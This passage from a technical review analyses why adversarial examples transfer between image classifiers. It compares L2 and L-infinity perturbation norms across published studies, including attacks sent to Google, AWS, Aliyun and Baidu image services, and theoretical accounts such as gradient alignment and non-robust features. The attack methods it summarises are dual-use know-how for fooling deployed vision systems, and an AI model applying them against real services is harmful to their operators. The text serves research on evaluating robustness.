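Chen and colleagues again stopped each attack when the ordinary loss $\mathcal L$ reached the preset level, so the examples had about equal loss on the surrogate but were further from the originals. Transfer rose for all seven attacks on all four surrogates. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the distance deliberately. But larger changes also degrade the image, and random noise alone caused many errors in Liu and colleagues' control experiment. Without a similar control, it is hard to know how much of the rise random noise of the same size would also have caused.

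The third test stopped each attack at an RMSE of 15. For each surrogate, the differences in success rate between attacks then almost vanished. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimiser hardly matters once the L2 norm is the same.

An RMSE of 15 is an unusual point for this comparison, though, because it leaves the attacks little choice in which pixel values to change. The mean squared change is 225 out of a possible 256, so an attack can leave at most 12% of the values unchanged, and only if it changes all the others by the full 16. The attacks can still differ in whether they raise or lower each value. At an RMSE of 7 they would have had much more choice and might not have converged. All seven attacks also follow gradients of the same loss on the same surrogate, so the result applies to differences between optimisers. Attacks that differ in other ways may behave differently.

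### Four commercial image services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, found an even stronger link with L2 when they sent adversarial examples to the commercial image-recognition services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Alibaba (Aliyun) and Baidu. They made 36,000 examples for each of two tasks by attacking 200 original images under each of 180 surrogate and attack settings. The tasks were to recognise objects from ten ImageNet classes and to classify faces by gender. Google's service did not offer gender classification.

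The services choose their own labels and return several at once, each with a confidence score. Mao and colleagues listed by hand which labels fit each class. They counted an image as misclassified if the service returned no fitting label above a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for the other two.

In the object task, the misclassification rate correlated at more than 0.8 with the L2 norm of the change, and at most 0.41 with the L-infinity norm. Because the two norms also correlate with each other, at 0.51, Mao and colleagues subtracted the part of L-infinity that L2 predicts. The remainder correlated with misclassification at between −0.04 and −0.07, so L-infinity added almost no information beyond L2.

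The study's design partly explains this. At least five of the nine attacks made changes as large as the same L-infinity limit allowed, 0.1 (25.5/255). Among those attacks, L2 varied but L-infinity did not, so L-infinity could not explain any difference in success.

Mao and colleagues also tested L2 directly, without using gradients. They changed every pixel value by 0.1, up or down at random, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns per image until one fooled the surrogate. These patterns have an RMSE of 25.5, the largest possible when no pixel value changes by more than 0.1, and they fooled the services more often than many of the gradient-based attacks.

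To interpret these rates, readers need to know how often the services fail on unaltered images. Mao and colleagues show this only as curves, but their regression results allow a rough estimate. Their DeepFool attack searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so its rate should be close to the rate for unaltered images. The regression also gives an estimate for FGSM. Both estimates apply to ResNet surrogates without pretraining or extra training data and assume that an attack adds the same number of points on every service.

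| Service | Random ±0.1 patterns | FGSM (estimate) | DeepFool (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 39.1% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| AWS | 16.5% | 14.7% | 2.4% |
| Aliyun | 25.4% | 14.0% | 1.7% |
| Baidu | 36.7% | 26.9% | 14.6% |

Nearly half of Google's 39.1% rate would probably have occurred without any attack. Compared with the DeepFool estimates, the random patterns added about 21 points on Google, 14 on AWS, 24 on Aliyun and 22 on Baidu. Google has the highest raw rate, but the patterns seem to have had the largest effect on Aliyun.

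The experiment shows that changes with a large L2 norm cause errors on these services. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because Mao and colleagues did not test the services on random patterns that had not fooled the surrogate. Choosing patterns that fooled the surrogate may have increased the errors, or any noise of this size might have caused as many. Liu and colleagues' control experiment used slightly smaller, unselected noise, which still caused many errors.

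Several other laboratory findings also held only partly on the commercial services, or not at all:

| Earlier laboratory finding | Result on the four services |
|---|---|
| Targeted examples almost never transfer | The surrogate's wrong label appeared 3% to 10% of the time |
| One-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones, and attacks that minimise the change transfer worst | Same order |
| Simpler surrogates work better | VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks by about 8 points |
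| Surrogates from the VGG family transfer best | No family was consistently best |
| A larger L-infinity budget greatly increases transfer | Success followed L2 much more closely |
| Examples transfer better if the surrogate's raw score for the wrong class is well ahead of the runner-up | The gap in probabilities was a better guide than the gap in raw scores |

The first difference may come from how Mao and colleagues counted matches. Even for untargeted attacks, they treated whatever wrong label the surrogate gave as the intended one, and they counted a match if that label appeared anywhere among the service's confident labels, even alongside the true label. Earlier studies usually required the target's top answer to be a wrong label the attacker had chosen beforehand.

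The second row fits the idea that L2 matters, because one-step attacks make the largest changes in L2 and attacks that minimise the change make the smallest.

### Similar L2 norms, very different success

If L2 norm explained transfer, attacks with the same L2 norm should transfer about equally well. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a good test because it compares a much wider range of attacks. It evaluates 23 transfer attacks against 11 defences, with PGD as a baseline and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. It uses 5,000 ImageNet images that four convolutional networks all classified correctly, and the surrogate in the main experiments is a ResNet-50.

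Zhao and colleagues sorted the attacks into five groups, according to whether they

- stabilise the gradient, for example with momentum,
- transform the input image,
- disrupt the surrogate's internal features,
- modify the surrogate, or
- train a network to generate the changes.

The study tested each attack with only its core technique and used the same settings for similar attacks. Earlier papers had sometimes averaged a new attack's gradients over many transformed copies of an image but used only one copy for the older attack. With equal numbers of copies, DI ("diverse inputs"), the oldest attack that transforms the input, beat the later ones.

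DI is like PGD, except that it randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. Its changes are also about the same size as PGD's. Zhao and colleagues report an average image quality (PSNR) of 27.99 dB for DI and 28.11 dB for PGD, which correspond to RMSEs of 10.2 and 10.0 if the maximum pixel value is 255. (They use the brightest value in each image instead of 255, so the true RMSEs may be a little lower, but the ratio between two attacks on the same images stays the same.) The table also includes their momentum attack and their results at half the budget.

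| Attack | L-infinity budget | RMSE | DenseNet-121 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16/255 | 10.0 | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| Momentum | 16/255 | 14.6 | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
| DI | 16/255 | 10.2 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 5.3 | 53.9% | 50.7% | 28.0% | 12.7% |
| Momentum | 8/255 | 6.3 | 67.2% | 59.9% | 39.4% | 17.3% |
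| DI | 8/255 | 5.4 | 91.6% | 92.6% | 46.4% | 20.7% |

Neither norm explains how often these attacks succeed. At 16/255, DI's changes are less than 2% larger than PGD's in L2, yet DI succeeds far more often on every target. The momentum attack's changes are over 40% larger than DI's, but it succeeds less often than DI on all of them. DI at 8/255 has about half the RMSE of PGD at 16/255, yet it succeeds more often on the three convolutional networks and nearly as often on the vision transformer.

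Across all the attacks in Zhao and colleagues' results, L2 predicts success much less well than it did for Mao and colleagues. The results have 25 rows, covering the 23 attacks, a second version of one of them, and PGD. Across these rows, the rank correlation between RMSE and success is about 0 for DenseNet-121 and 0.5 for the vision transformer. The correlation is low for DenseNet-121 partly because about half the attacks succeed more than 95% of the time there, so their success rates differ little.

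A simple approximation suggests why L2 works well in some comparisons and badly in others. If the target's loss behaved like a straight line near the original image, a change $\delta$ would raise it by

$$g_t\cdot\delta=\lVert g_t\rVert_2\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\ \cos\theta$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the target's loss and $\theta$ is the angle between that gradient and the change. The L2 norm of the change is only one of three factors. The first depends on the target, and the last on how well the attack's direction suits the target. Chen and colleagues' seven attacks all followed the same surrogate's gradients, so their directions were probably similar and the L2 norm made most of the difference. DI follows the gradients of resized images instead, and presumably finds a direction that suits other models better. Changes of 16/255 are too large for the approximation to be accurate, but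 it shows why fixing the L2 norm would not make all attacks equal.

The high correlation that Mao and colleagues found is also consistent with this. Their attacks ranged from DeepFool, which makes tiny changes, to FGSM, which changes every value by 0.1. Over such a wide range of sizes, the L2 norm is likely to matter more than differences in direction.

### Attacks that minimise the norm

*AttackBench* (2024) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which maximise the error within a ball of given radius ε, from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error. Minimum-norm attacks are useful for measuring robustness because, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out, a single run gives the model's accuracy at every budget. Once the attack has found the smallest successful change for each image, one can count the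 images whose change is smaller than any chosen ε. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each new ε.

Minimum-norm attacks transfer badly because they stop just across the surrogate's decision boundary. *TREND* (2020) reports that PGD's examples transferred more readily than those from DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which both minimise the perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, κ, for how far the wrong class's raw score must lead the runner-up. *TREND* reports that raising κ from zero improved transfer but required a larger change to the input. Mao and colleagues found that raising κ often did not improve transfer to commercial services. For one surrogate, raising κ from 60 to 200 did not improve the success rate on AWS, even though fewer attacks produced an adversarial example at the higher setting. Moving further past the surrogate's decision boundary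 seems to improve transfer only up to a point.

*HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of attack. It runs a fixed-budget attack on the surrogate and sends the result to the target. If the target still classifies the image correctly, it doubles the budget and retries. After the first success, it repeatedly tries a budget halfway between the largest that failed and the smallest that worked. This gives the smallest budget at which a particular image transfers, so attacks can be compared by the size of the change they need. Wu and colleagues applied the method to 41 implementations of attacks under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. The method has to query the target, which an ordinary transfer attack cannot do.

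Success rates are harder to compare across norms because the perturbation budgets need to match. In *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, Idika and Akturk (2021) tested 40 combinations of attack and norm on small networks, using 500 images from CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour pictures). They concluded that L-infinity versions of an attack generally transfer better than L1 or L2 versions, but they also found that the L-infinity images were less similar to the originals, as measured by SSIM.

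Idika and Akturk set ε to 1.0 for every norm, though, which allows very different amounts of change under each. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L-infinity budget of 1.0 lets an attacker turn an image into any other image. An L2 budget of 1.0 limits the RMSE to about 4.6 on the 0–255 scale. Under an L1 budget of 1.0, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values equally can move each by less than 0.1 on that scale. The experiment mostly compares large changes with small ones, so it can't show that L-infinity changes transfer better than L2 changes of similar size.

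### Changing only part of the image

The L2 norm is also the same wherever in the image a change falls, but the location affects whether the example transfers. In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) started with 2,000 transferable examples for each source-target pair among three ImageNet networks. They then repeated the attack, which had no norm bound, on the same original images but let it change only a central square, an outer frame or a random selection of pixels. On average, 76% of the examples still transferred.

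When the early network AlexNet was the surrogate and ResNet-50 the target, changes to the whole image had an average L2 norm of 6.39 and an average L-infinity norm of 0.05, on a 0-to-1 scale. When changes were limited to a central square of 90 by 90 pixels, the L2 norm fell to 5.33 and the L-infinity norm rose to 0.11. One attack can therefore have a smaller L2 norm than another but a larger L-infinity norm. Limiting changes to an outer frame with about as many pixels as the square required much larger norms, 10.1 for L2 and 0.20 for L-infinity.

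Changes to the centre of a photograph are more effective, which isn't surprising because the centre usually contains the subject. Comparing the averages fairly would take some care, because those for partial changes cover only the examples that still transferred, and those examples probably came from easier images. This bias can't easily explain the difference between centre and frame, because it affects both sets of averages. Ozbulak and colleagues also found that 43% of the partial changes had a lower L-infinity norm than the corresponding change to the whole image, even though the average for partial changes was higher.

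### What a second norm adds

Chen and colleagues recommend that studies report the RMSE as well as the L-infinity budget, and ideally compare attacks at the same value of both. This would show how much of an attack's advantage comes from making larger changes. Zhao and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for momentum. At 8/255, the momentum attack fooled DenseNet-121 67% of the time with an RMSE of 6.3, while PGD fooled it 54% of the time with an RMSE of 5.3. Linear interpolation between PGD's results at its two budgets suggests that PGD would reach about 59% at an RMSE of 6.3. On this estimate, larger changes account for about 5 points of the momentum attack's 13-point lead, and the rest is a real advantage of momentum.

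A second, smaller L-infinity budget is easier to add. According to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), recent attacks and benchmarks have shifted from 16/255 to 8/255 and sometimes 4/255, because strong attacks now succeed relatively easily at 16/255. *BlackboxBench* (2023) reports that success rises with the budget at a similar rate for most transfer attacks. For those attacks, a smaller budget lowers all their scores without changing their ranking much, and it doesn't correct for differences in L2.

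Some rankings depend on the budget. CDA, one of the attacks in Zhao and colleagues' table, uses a trained network to generate its changes and then clips them to the allowed size. At 16/255, it beats the momentum attack on all four targets, by 99.2% to 85.7% on DenseNet-121 and by 82.1% to 31.4% on the vision transformer. At 8/255, it loses on three of the four, including DenseNet-121, where it reaches 45.4% against 67.2%. CDA has the larger RMSE at both budgets, so someone who measured only L2 would not have predicted the reversal.

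## Which explanations of transfer depend on the norm?

Most explanations of transfer assume only that the attacker has some set of allowed changes, and a p-norm ball is one such set. But their numerical results depend on the norm, and basic conclusions, such as which of two models is more vulnerable, can depend on it too.

### Gradient alignment

The straight-line approximation that helped explain DI's advantage over PGD takes the change $\delta$ as given. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, also work out which change an attacker would choose. The attacker sees only the surrogate's gradient $g_s$, so they pick the allowed $\delta$ with the largest $g_s\cdot\delta$. Under L-infinity this is the FGSM step, and under L2 it is a step along $g_s$. If the target's gradient is $g_t$, the target's loss then rises by about

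$$\epsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert_2\,\cos(g_s,g_t)\ \text{ under L2,}\qquad \epsilon\; g_t\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_s)\ \text{ under L-infinity.}$$

Under L1, the attacker spends the whole budget on the value where $g_s$ is largest.

Suppose an image has four pixel values and the surrogate's gradient is (4, 1, 1, 1). Target A has the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1), and target B has (3, 0, 0, 0). With the budgets below, all three changes have an L2 length of 1.

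| Bound | Change | Rise in A's loss | Rise in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, ε = 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| L2, ε = 1 | (0.92, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23) | 1.61 | 2.75 |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.5 |

B looks more vulnerable than A under L1 and L2, but less vulnerable under L-infinity. B's loss depends on a single value, and an L-infinity bound limits how far any single value can move. A's loss depends equally on all four values, so it rises most when all four move together.

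Demontis and colleagues separate the target's own vulnerability from its alignment with the surrogate. Vulnerability is the largest rise per unit of budget that an attacker could cause if they knew $g_t$. Alignment is the share of that maximum that the transferred change achieves. Under L2, this share is the cosine between the two gradients, which is 0.80 for A and 0.92 for B. They note that the definition "slightly changes" for other norms. In the L-infinity case it becomes

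$$\frac{g_t\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_s)}{\lVert g_t\rVert_1}$$

which falls below 1 only if the two gradients disagree in sign somewhere. Both targets score a full 1 here. A study that measures cosines but attacks under L-infinity could therefore rank its targets wrongly.

A third factor in their account does not involve a norm. It is how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when the surrogate trains on different samples of data. If the loss varies a lot, an attack may exploit a quirk of the surrogate that the target lacks.

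The experiments cover two norms. With an L2 bound on handwritten eights and nines, attacks came closer to the effect of a direct attack on the target when the surrogate's gradients aligned better with the target's. The main results also held with an L1 bound on Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a program.

Random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees, were easy to fool with L2 attacks on digits but much more robust to L1 attacks on malware. Demontis and colleagues explain that an L2 attack changes almost every value slightly, and a tiny change may switch a tree's answer. One tree tested whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L1 attack changes few features, so it rarely affects every tree. This explanation is plausible, but the data changed along with the norm, so the comparison can't isolate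 the norm's effect.

The gradients of large networks may align only weakly, but weak alignment can be enough for transfer if the perturbation budget is large. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet models were almost orthogonal. With a cosine of 0.05, a transferred L2 attack needs 20 times the budget of a direct one. If the direct attack needed an RMSE of 0.5, the transferred attack would need 10, well within what studies usually allow. A cosine of 0.05 is also far above chance for a 224×224 image, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in absolute value.

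Demontis and colleagues define their general attack for any set of feasible changes, and the ratio of transferred to direct effect also makes sense for any such set. Gu and colleagues describe a similar measure that compares how far the two attacks move the target's output. Only the formulas for the best change and the resulting rise in loss depend on a particular norm.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

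A single gradient gives one best direction of attack. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, looked for more, because two models that are each vulnerable in many directions are more likely to have some in common. They searched for mutually orthogonal changes, each with an L2 length of at most $\epsilon$ and each raising the surrogate's loss by at least $\gamma$. Under the straight-line approximation, the largest possible number of such changes is about

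$$k\approx\left(\frac{\epsilon\,\lVert g_s\rVert_2}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

This follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Each change needs a component of at least $\gamma/\epsilon$ along the gradient, and the squares of these components can't add up to more than $\lVert g_s\rVert_2^2$. Doubling the budget therefore quadruples the number of directions.

For two fully connected digit classifiers and an L2 budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions that fooled the surrogate, 25 of which also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the surrogate's directions, scaled to the full budget, fooled the target 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, only about 2 of the surrogate's 15 directions transferred.

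The figure of 25 is a count for one pair of small networks and an L2 budget equivalent to an RMSE of 45 on the 0–255 scale, but later work often repeats it without the budget. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) cites it in arguing that testers should use surrogates whose adversarial subspaces overlap as little as possible. Cox and Bunzel consider mapping the overlap infeasible, so they suggest choosing surrogates by how similarly the networks respond to the same inputs. Unlike the count of 25, that measure doesn't need a limit on the attacker's changes.

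The counting argument depends on the L2 norm, and Tramèr and colleagues leave the L-infinity version as an open problem. The broader idea of several independent directions doesn't depend on L2. For malware, they split the most influential features into separate groups and changed one group at a time.

They also measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries are. Starting from a digit image, they moved in a straight line until each model changed its answer. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. Adversarially training the target increased that gap to 0.63, so an attack of length 5 would still usually cross both boundaries.

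The choice of norm matters little here because, along a fixed line, switching norms multiplies both distances by the same factor, so it can't change which is larger for a given image. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also relatively close along random lines and lines towards an image of another class, which gives some reason to expect larger changes to transfer too. But a gradual rotation doesn't follow a straight line through pixel space, so these measurements don't directly cover it.

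In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues used no surrogate and shifted images of threes and sevens along the difference between the average three and the average seven. A shift of L2 length 4 reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98% to 39%, and a convolutional network's from almost 100% to 76%. They prove that such shifts fool a model if its internal features sufficiently preserve the direction between the class averages. The norm only sets the length of the shift, and an L-infinity version also worked on all ten digits.

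Two accurate models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples that don't transfer between them. Tramèr and colleagues added a mark to two central pixels in images of threes and sevens. The mark had the same sign in both pixels for sevens and opposite signs for threes. A quadratic model can use this pattern, but a linear one can't. Before they added the mark, adversarial examples transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, small perturbations still fooled each model, but those that fooled one didn't fool the other. Transfer evidently depends on what the models learn from the data, as well as on how large a perturbation the attacker can make.

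### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain transfer by what models learn. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is also robust if the correlation survives the worst change in an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

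$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma\ >\ 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test. Models trained on similar data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so a change that exploits them in one model often fools another.

The set $\Delta(x)$ can contain any changes, and its contents determine which features are non-robust. Suppose a model recognises fire engines partly by their red paint. A small L2 change can't turn the whole vehicle green, so redness is probably robust against an attacker limited to such changes. An attacker who may recolour the image can remove the redness completely. The explanation then predicts that recolouring will transfer to any model that also relies on redness. Some later papers use a narrower definition. For example, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) allows only changes in an L2 ball.

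Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features help with classification. They slightly altered each training image so that a standard model gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. To people, the new training set looked mislabelled. Yet a model trained on it classified 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the wrong labels were random, and 44% when each class always received the same wrong label. The second result is more striking because a model that relied on the visible content would have consistently given wrong answers.

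They then trained five network architectures on the second type of data, made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from this data were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The explanation predicts this correlation, though five architectures are a small sample.

These experiments used a norm ball but don't strictly need one. The changes do have to leave the original content in place, so that the model can't learn the new label from that content. Someone could repeat the experiments with recolouring, as long as they checked that colour wasn't an ordinary visible clue to the new label.

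The theory that Ilyas and colleagues propose depends on the L2 norm. It considers two classes whose data form Gaussian clouds, wide in some directions and narrow in others. A step that is short in L2 can greatly affect the classifier's output if it goes in a narrow direction. The theory derives the model's vulnerability from this mismatch between a step's L2 length and its effect on the classifier. The resulting formula describes the vulnerability of a single model, and the theory doesn't model transfer separately.

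*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as this account suggests. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just a classifier for one task.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, keep the idea of non-robust features but argue that some adversarial examples don't use them. They call these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one trained model. To identify bugs, they train four more copies of the model from different random starting points. They treat an adversarial example as a bug if it barely changes the copies' average output.

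At small L-infinity budgets, many successful examples were bugs. Above a certain budget, most successful examples used features that the copies shared. The budget therefore affects which explanation applies, and this may be another reason larger changes transfer better.

By this definition, bugs transfer poorly to the copies, so that finding alone would be circular. In a more independent test, Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes from the model's training to two sets of adversarial examples. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while examples made specifically not to transfer returned to the original label 86% of the time. This suggests a real difference between the two kinds, although the edits were used to test existing norm-bounded attacks, not as attacks themselves.

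### Bounds from smoothness

Gradients at the original image describe only the start of an attack. *TRS* (2021) extends the alignment account to changes of finite size by limiting how quickly gradients can vary. A model is $\beta$-smooth if moving an image by an L2 distance $r$ never changes the loss gradient by more than $\beta r$. The paper proves that the probability of a successful targeted transfer is at most

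$$\frac{\xi_s+\xi_t}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+S)/2}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_s$ and $\xi_t$ are the two models' average losses on ordinary data, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label on an unaltered image, $B$ is the largest gradient length, and $S$ is the largest cosine between the models' gradients. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

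The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. Even when the gradients are orthogonal, a change halfway between them has 71% of the greatest first-order effect on each model. Two models with nearly identical decision boundaries can also have orthogonal gradients almost everywhere if the boundaries are jagged enough, but limiting $\beta$ rules this out.

The bound doesn't cover ordinary networks at the perturbation sizes usually used in transfer attacks. The L2 radius that contains the usual L-infinity ball is 24.3. If $\epsilon$ is set to that radius, the chosen label starts with a loss of 10, the models' gradients are orthogonal and $\beta$ is zero, then the denominator is positive only if $B$ is below 0.24. With $B$ that small, a perturbation of L2 length 2.5 could reduce the loss by at most 0.6, far too little to overturn a confident answer. Yet Szegedy and colleagues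 changed AlexNet's answers with perturbations of about that length.

This proof uses the L2 norm for the ball, the cosine and the smoothness. The paper also derives a lower bound on transfer for attacks limited by the total variation distance between the original and altered data distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it doesn't require a pixel norm.

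*TRS* also trains groups of digit models to have dissimilar gradients and smooth losses. Under an L-infinity PGD attack of size 0.1, groups trained only for dissimilar gradients classified 0% of images correctly, while groups trained for both classified 93% correctly, so the benefit of smoothness is not limited to L2 attacks. But PGD attacked each whole group directly, so the models may have become harder to fool rather than less likely to share errors.

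### From pixel changes to edits

None of these papers derives a first-order account for edits such as rotation or recolouring, but the chain rule gives one. Write the edited image as $x'=T(x,\theta)$, where $\theta$ lists the edit's settings and $\theta=0$ leaves the image unchanged. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $T$ at $\theta=0$, the table of rates at which each pixel value changes with each setting. For a small edit,

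$$x'\approx x+J\theta,\qquad \text{rise in the target's loss}\approx g_t\cdot J\theta=(J^{\top}g_t)\cdot\theta$$

If the attacker may choose any $\theta$ with an L2 length of up to $\eta$, the best choice for the surrogate points along $J^{\top}g_s$. The target's loss then rises by about

$$\eta\,\lVert J^{\top}g_t\rVert_2\,\cos(J^{\top}g_s,\,J^{\top}g_t)$$

This is the earlier L2 formula with each pixel gradient multiplied by $J^{\top}$ to give a gradient with respect to the edit's settings. Transfer depends on whether these new gradients align, and alignment of the pixel gradients is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

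A brightness edit on four pixel values shows why. It adds the same amount to every value, so $J^{\top}g$ is the sum of the gradient's entries. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the target's is (0, 1, 0, 0). The pixel gradients are orthogonal, but both sums are 1, so brightening the image raises both losses. Now suppose the gradients are (3, −2, 0, 0) and (2, −3, 0, 0). Their cosine is 0.92, but the sums are 1 and −1, so brightening raises the surrogate's loss and lowers the target's.

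An edit with few settings might transfer more easily than a pixel attack, because the direction of change that fools one model has fewer ways to differ from the direction that fools another. With a single setting, the only choice of direction is up or down. The attacker also has fewer ways to fool the surrogate, and may have to change the setting a lot to do it.

Even without the pixel norm, this account needs a limit on $\theta$ to define how large an edit may be, and the units of $\theta$ matter. If an edit combines rotation and brightness, measuring the angle in radians instead of degrees changes the cosine and the attacker's best choice.

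Large edits break the approximation. The models' gradients change as the edit grows, so gradients that align well at the original image may not stay aligned. The edit itself may also be far from linear. For instance, shifting a pattern of one-pixel stripes by two pixels restores the original pattern except at the edges, but a linear approximation would predict twice the change of a one-pixel shift. Some edits have no small version at all. For example, a generative model may redraw every pixel even when instructed to leave the picture unchanged. Whether large edits transfer therefore has to be tested experimentally.

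### Transfer defined by indistinguishability

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, define transferable attacks without any distance between an original and an altered input. The attacker sends the defender a set of inputs, and the defender has to label them. The attack has to meet three conditions for some error rate $e$:

- The defender has enough computing resources to learn a model with an error rate of at most $e$ on ordinary data.
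- Every defender within a stated resource limit gets more than $2e$ of the attacker's inputs wrong.
- No such defender can distinguish the attacker's inputs from ordinary data much better than by guessing.

The last condition replaces the norm bound. It resembles the requirement that an image look unsuspicious on its own, except that the image must pass a computational test instead of a person's inspection. The definition is also much stricter than the usual one, because an attack that fools a hundred existing networks still fails if someone could build a defender that resists it or a detector that spots it.

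The main theorem states that every learnable classification task allows at least one of a transferable attack, an adversarial defence and a watermark. A defence here either labels the attacker's inputs accurately enough or detects the attack. A watermark is a hidden weakness that a model's owner plants to prove ownership and that others with limited resources can't find or remove. The proof treats planting and removing watermarks as a game and considers each side's best strategy. It doesn't show which of the three exists for photographs.

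Głuch and colleagues construct one task with a transferable attack. Half of its data are points on a circle, labeled by which side of a hidden line they fall on. The other half are encrypted versions of such points. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, picks a point close to it and encrypts that point. The defender can't tell that the encrypted point is unusually hard to classify.

With $e=1\%$, the best model the defender has the resources to train may misclassify only 0.1% of all points. But its mistakes lie near the line, so it gets about 10% of the attacker's encrypted points wrong. The attacker sends encrypted points only half the time, to match the ordinary data, so the overall error rate is about 5%, above the required 2%. The attacker achieves this with fewer resources than the defender. The example proves that such attacks can exist, but it falls outside the main theorem's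 setting because an encrypted input has many valid encrypted answers.

Two further results limit where these attacks can occur. Any task that allows such an attack also yields two kinds of data that differ greatly in their statistics but that no efficient program can tell apart, a basic ingredient of cryptography. Also, if the possible labelling rules have a bounded VC dimension (a standard measure of their complexity), a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. No attack on such a task can meet all three conditions against a defender with enough resources, whatever changes the attacker makes to the inputs.

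## Do findings about transfer hold for images changed without a norm bound?

Images changed without a norm bound often fool models other than the surrogate. Recent attacks of this kind also do fairly well on vision transformers, where older norm-bounded attacks are weak. Whether the missing bound explains these results is less clear, because few studies compare attacks whose changes are equally visible.

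Researchers have disagreed about whether unrestricted changes transfer better than small norm-bounded ones. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) stated that they generally do, while *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) stated that most unrestricted attacks transfer worse. The disagreement is partly because "unrestricted" covers attacks with little in common. *SCA* (2024) sorts them by whether they change shape, texture or colour, and adds a newer group that works inside generative models.

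### Moving pixels

Spatial attacks keep an image's colours but move them to new positions. A rotation combined with a shift has only three settings: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. A program fills each pixel of the new image by finding the matching point in the original and mixing the colours of the nearest pixels. Rotating a 224×224 image by 5 degrees moves its corners by about 14 pixels but a point 10 pixels from the centre by less than one.

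With so few settings, the attacker doesn't need gradients. Combining 21 angles with 11 horizontal and 11 vertical shifts gives 2,541 candidates, and the attacker keeps the one with the highest loss on the surrogate.

A smooth warp gives every pixel $i$ its own small displacement $u_i$. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 100 and 180. Reading the image 0.3 pixels further to the right turns the first value into $0.7\times100+0.3\times180=124$. That change of 24 breaks an L-infinity limit of 16, although nothing has moved by even a third of a pixel. The new value varies smoothly with the displacement, so the attacker can follow the surrogate's gradient:

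$$\max_u\ \mathcal L\big(f_s(\mathrm{warp}(x,u)),y\big)-\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ \text{next to}\ i}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert_2^2$$

The second term penalises differences in how neighbouring pixels move. With a large $\lambda$ the picture bends smoothly, like a rubber sheet, and with $\lambda=0$ it can break up into scattered pixels.

Evidence about transfer is scarcest for this family of changes. Azulay and Weiss found that shifting an image by one pixel can change the answers of several networks, but they did not test whether shifts chosen to fool one network also fool another. The most detailed studies of unrestricted transfer test recolouring and redrawing instead.

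### Recolouring the picture

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, give an image new colours that real scenes of the same kind might have. Their attack, NCF, starts with four steps:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into regions such as sky, car or grass.
2. For each kind of region, the attack randomly draws one of 20 colour schemes from a library built from real photographs.
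3. It mixes these schemes in proportion to the regions' areas, which gives a target set of colours for the whole image.
4. It moves every pixel's colour towards that target with a single formula.

The formula treats a pixel $x$ as three numbers, one for lightness and two for colour:

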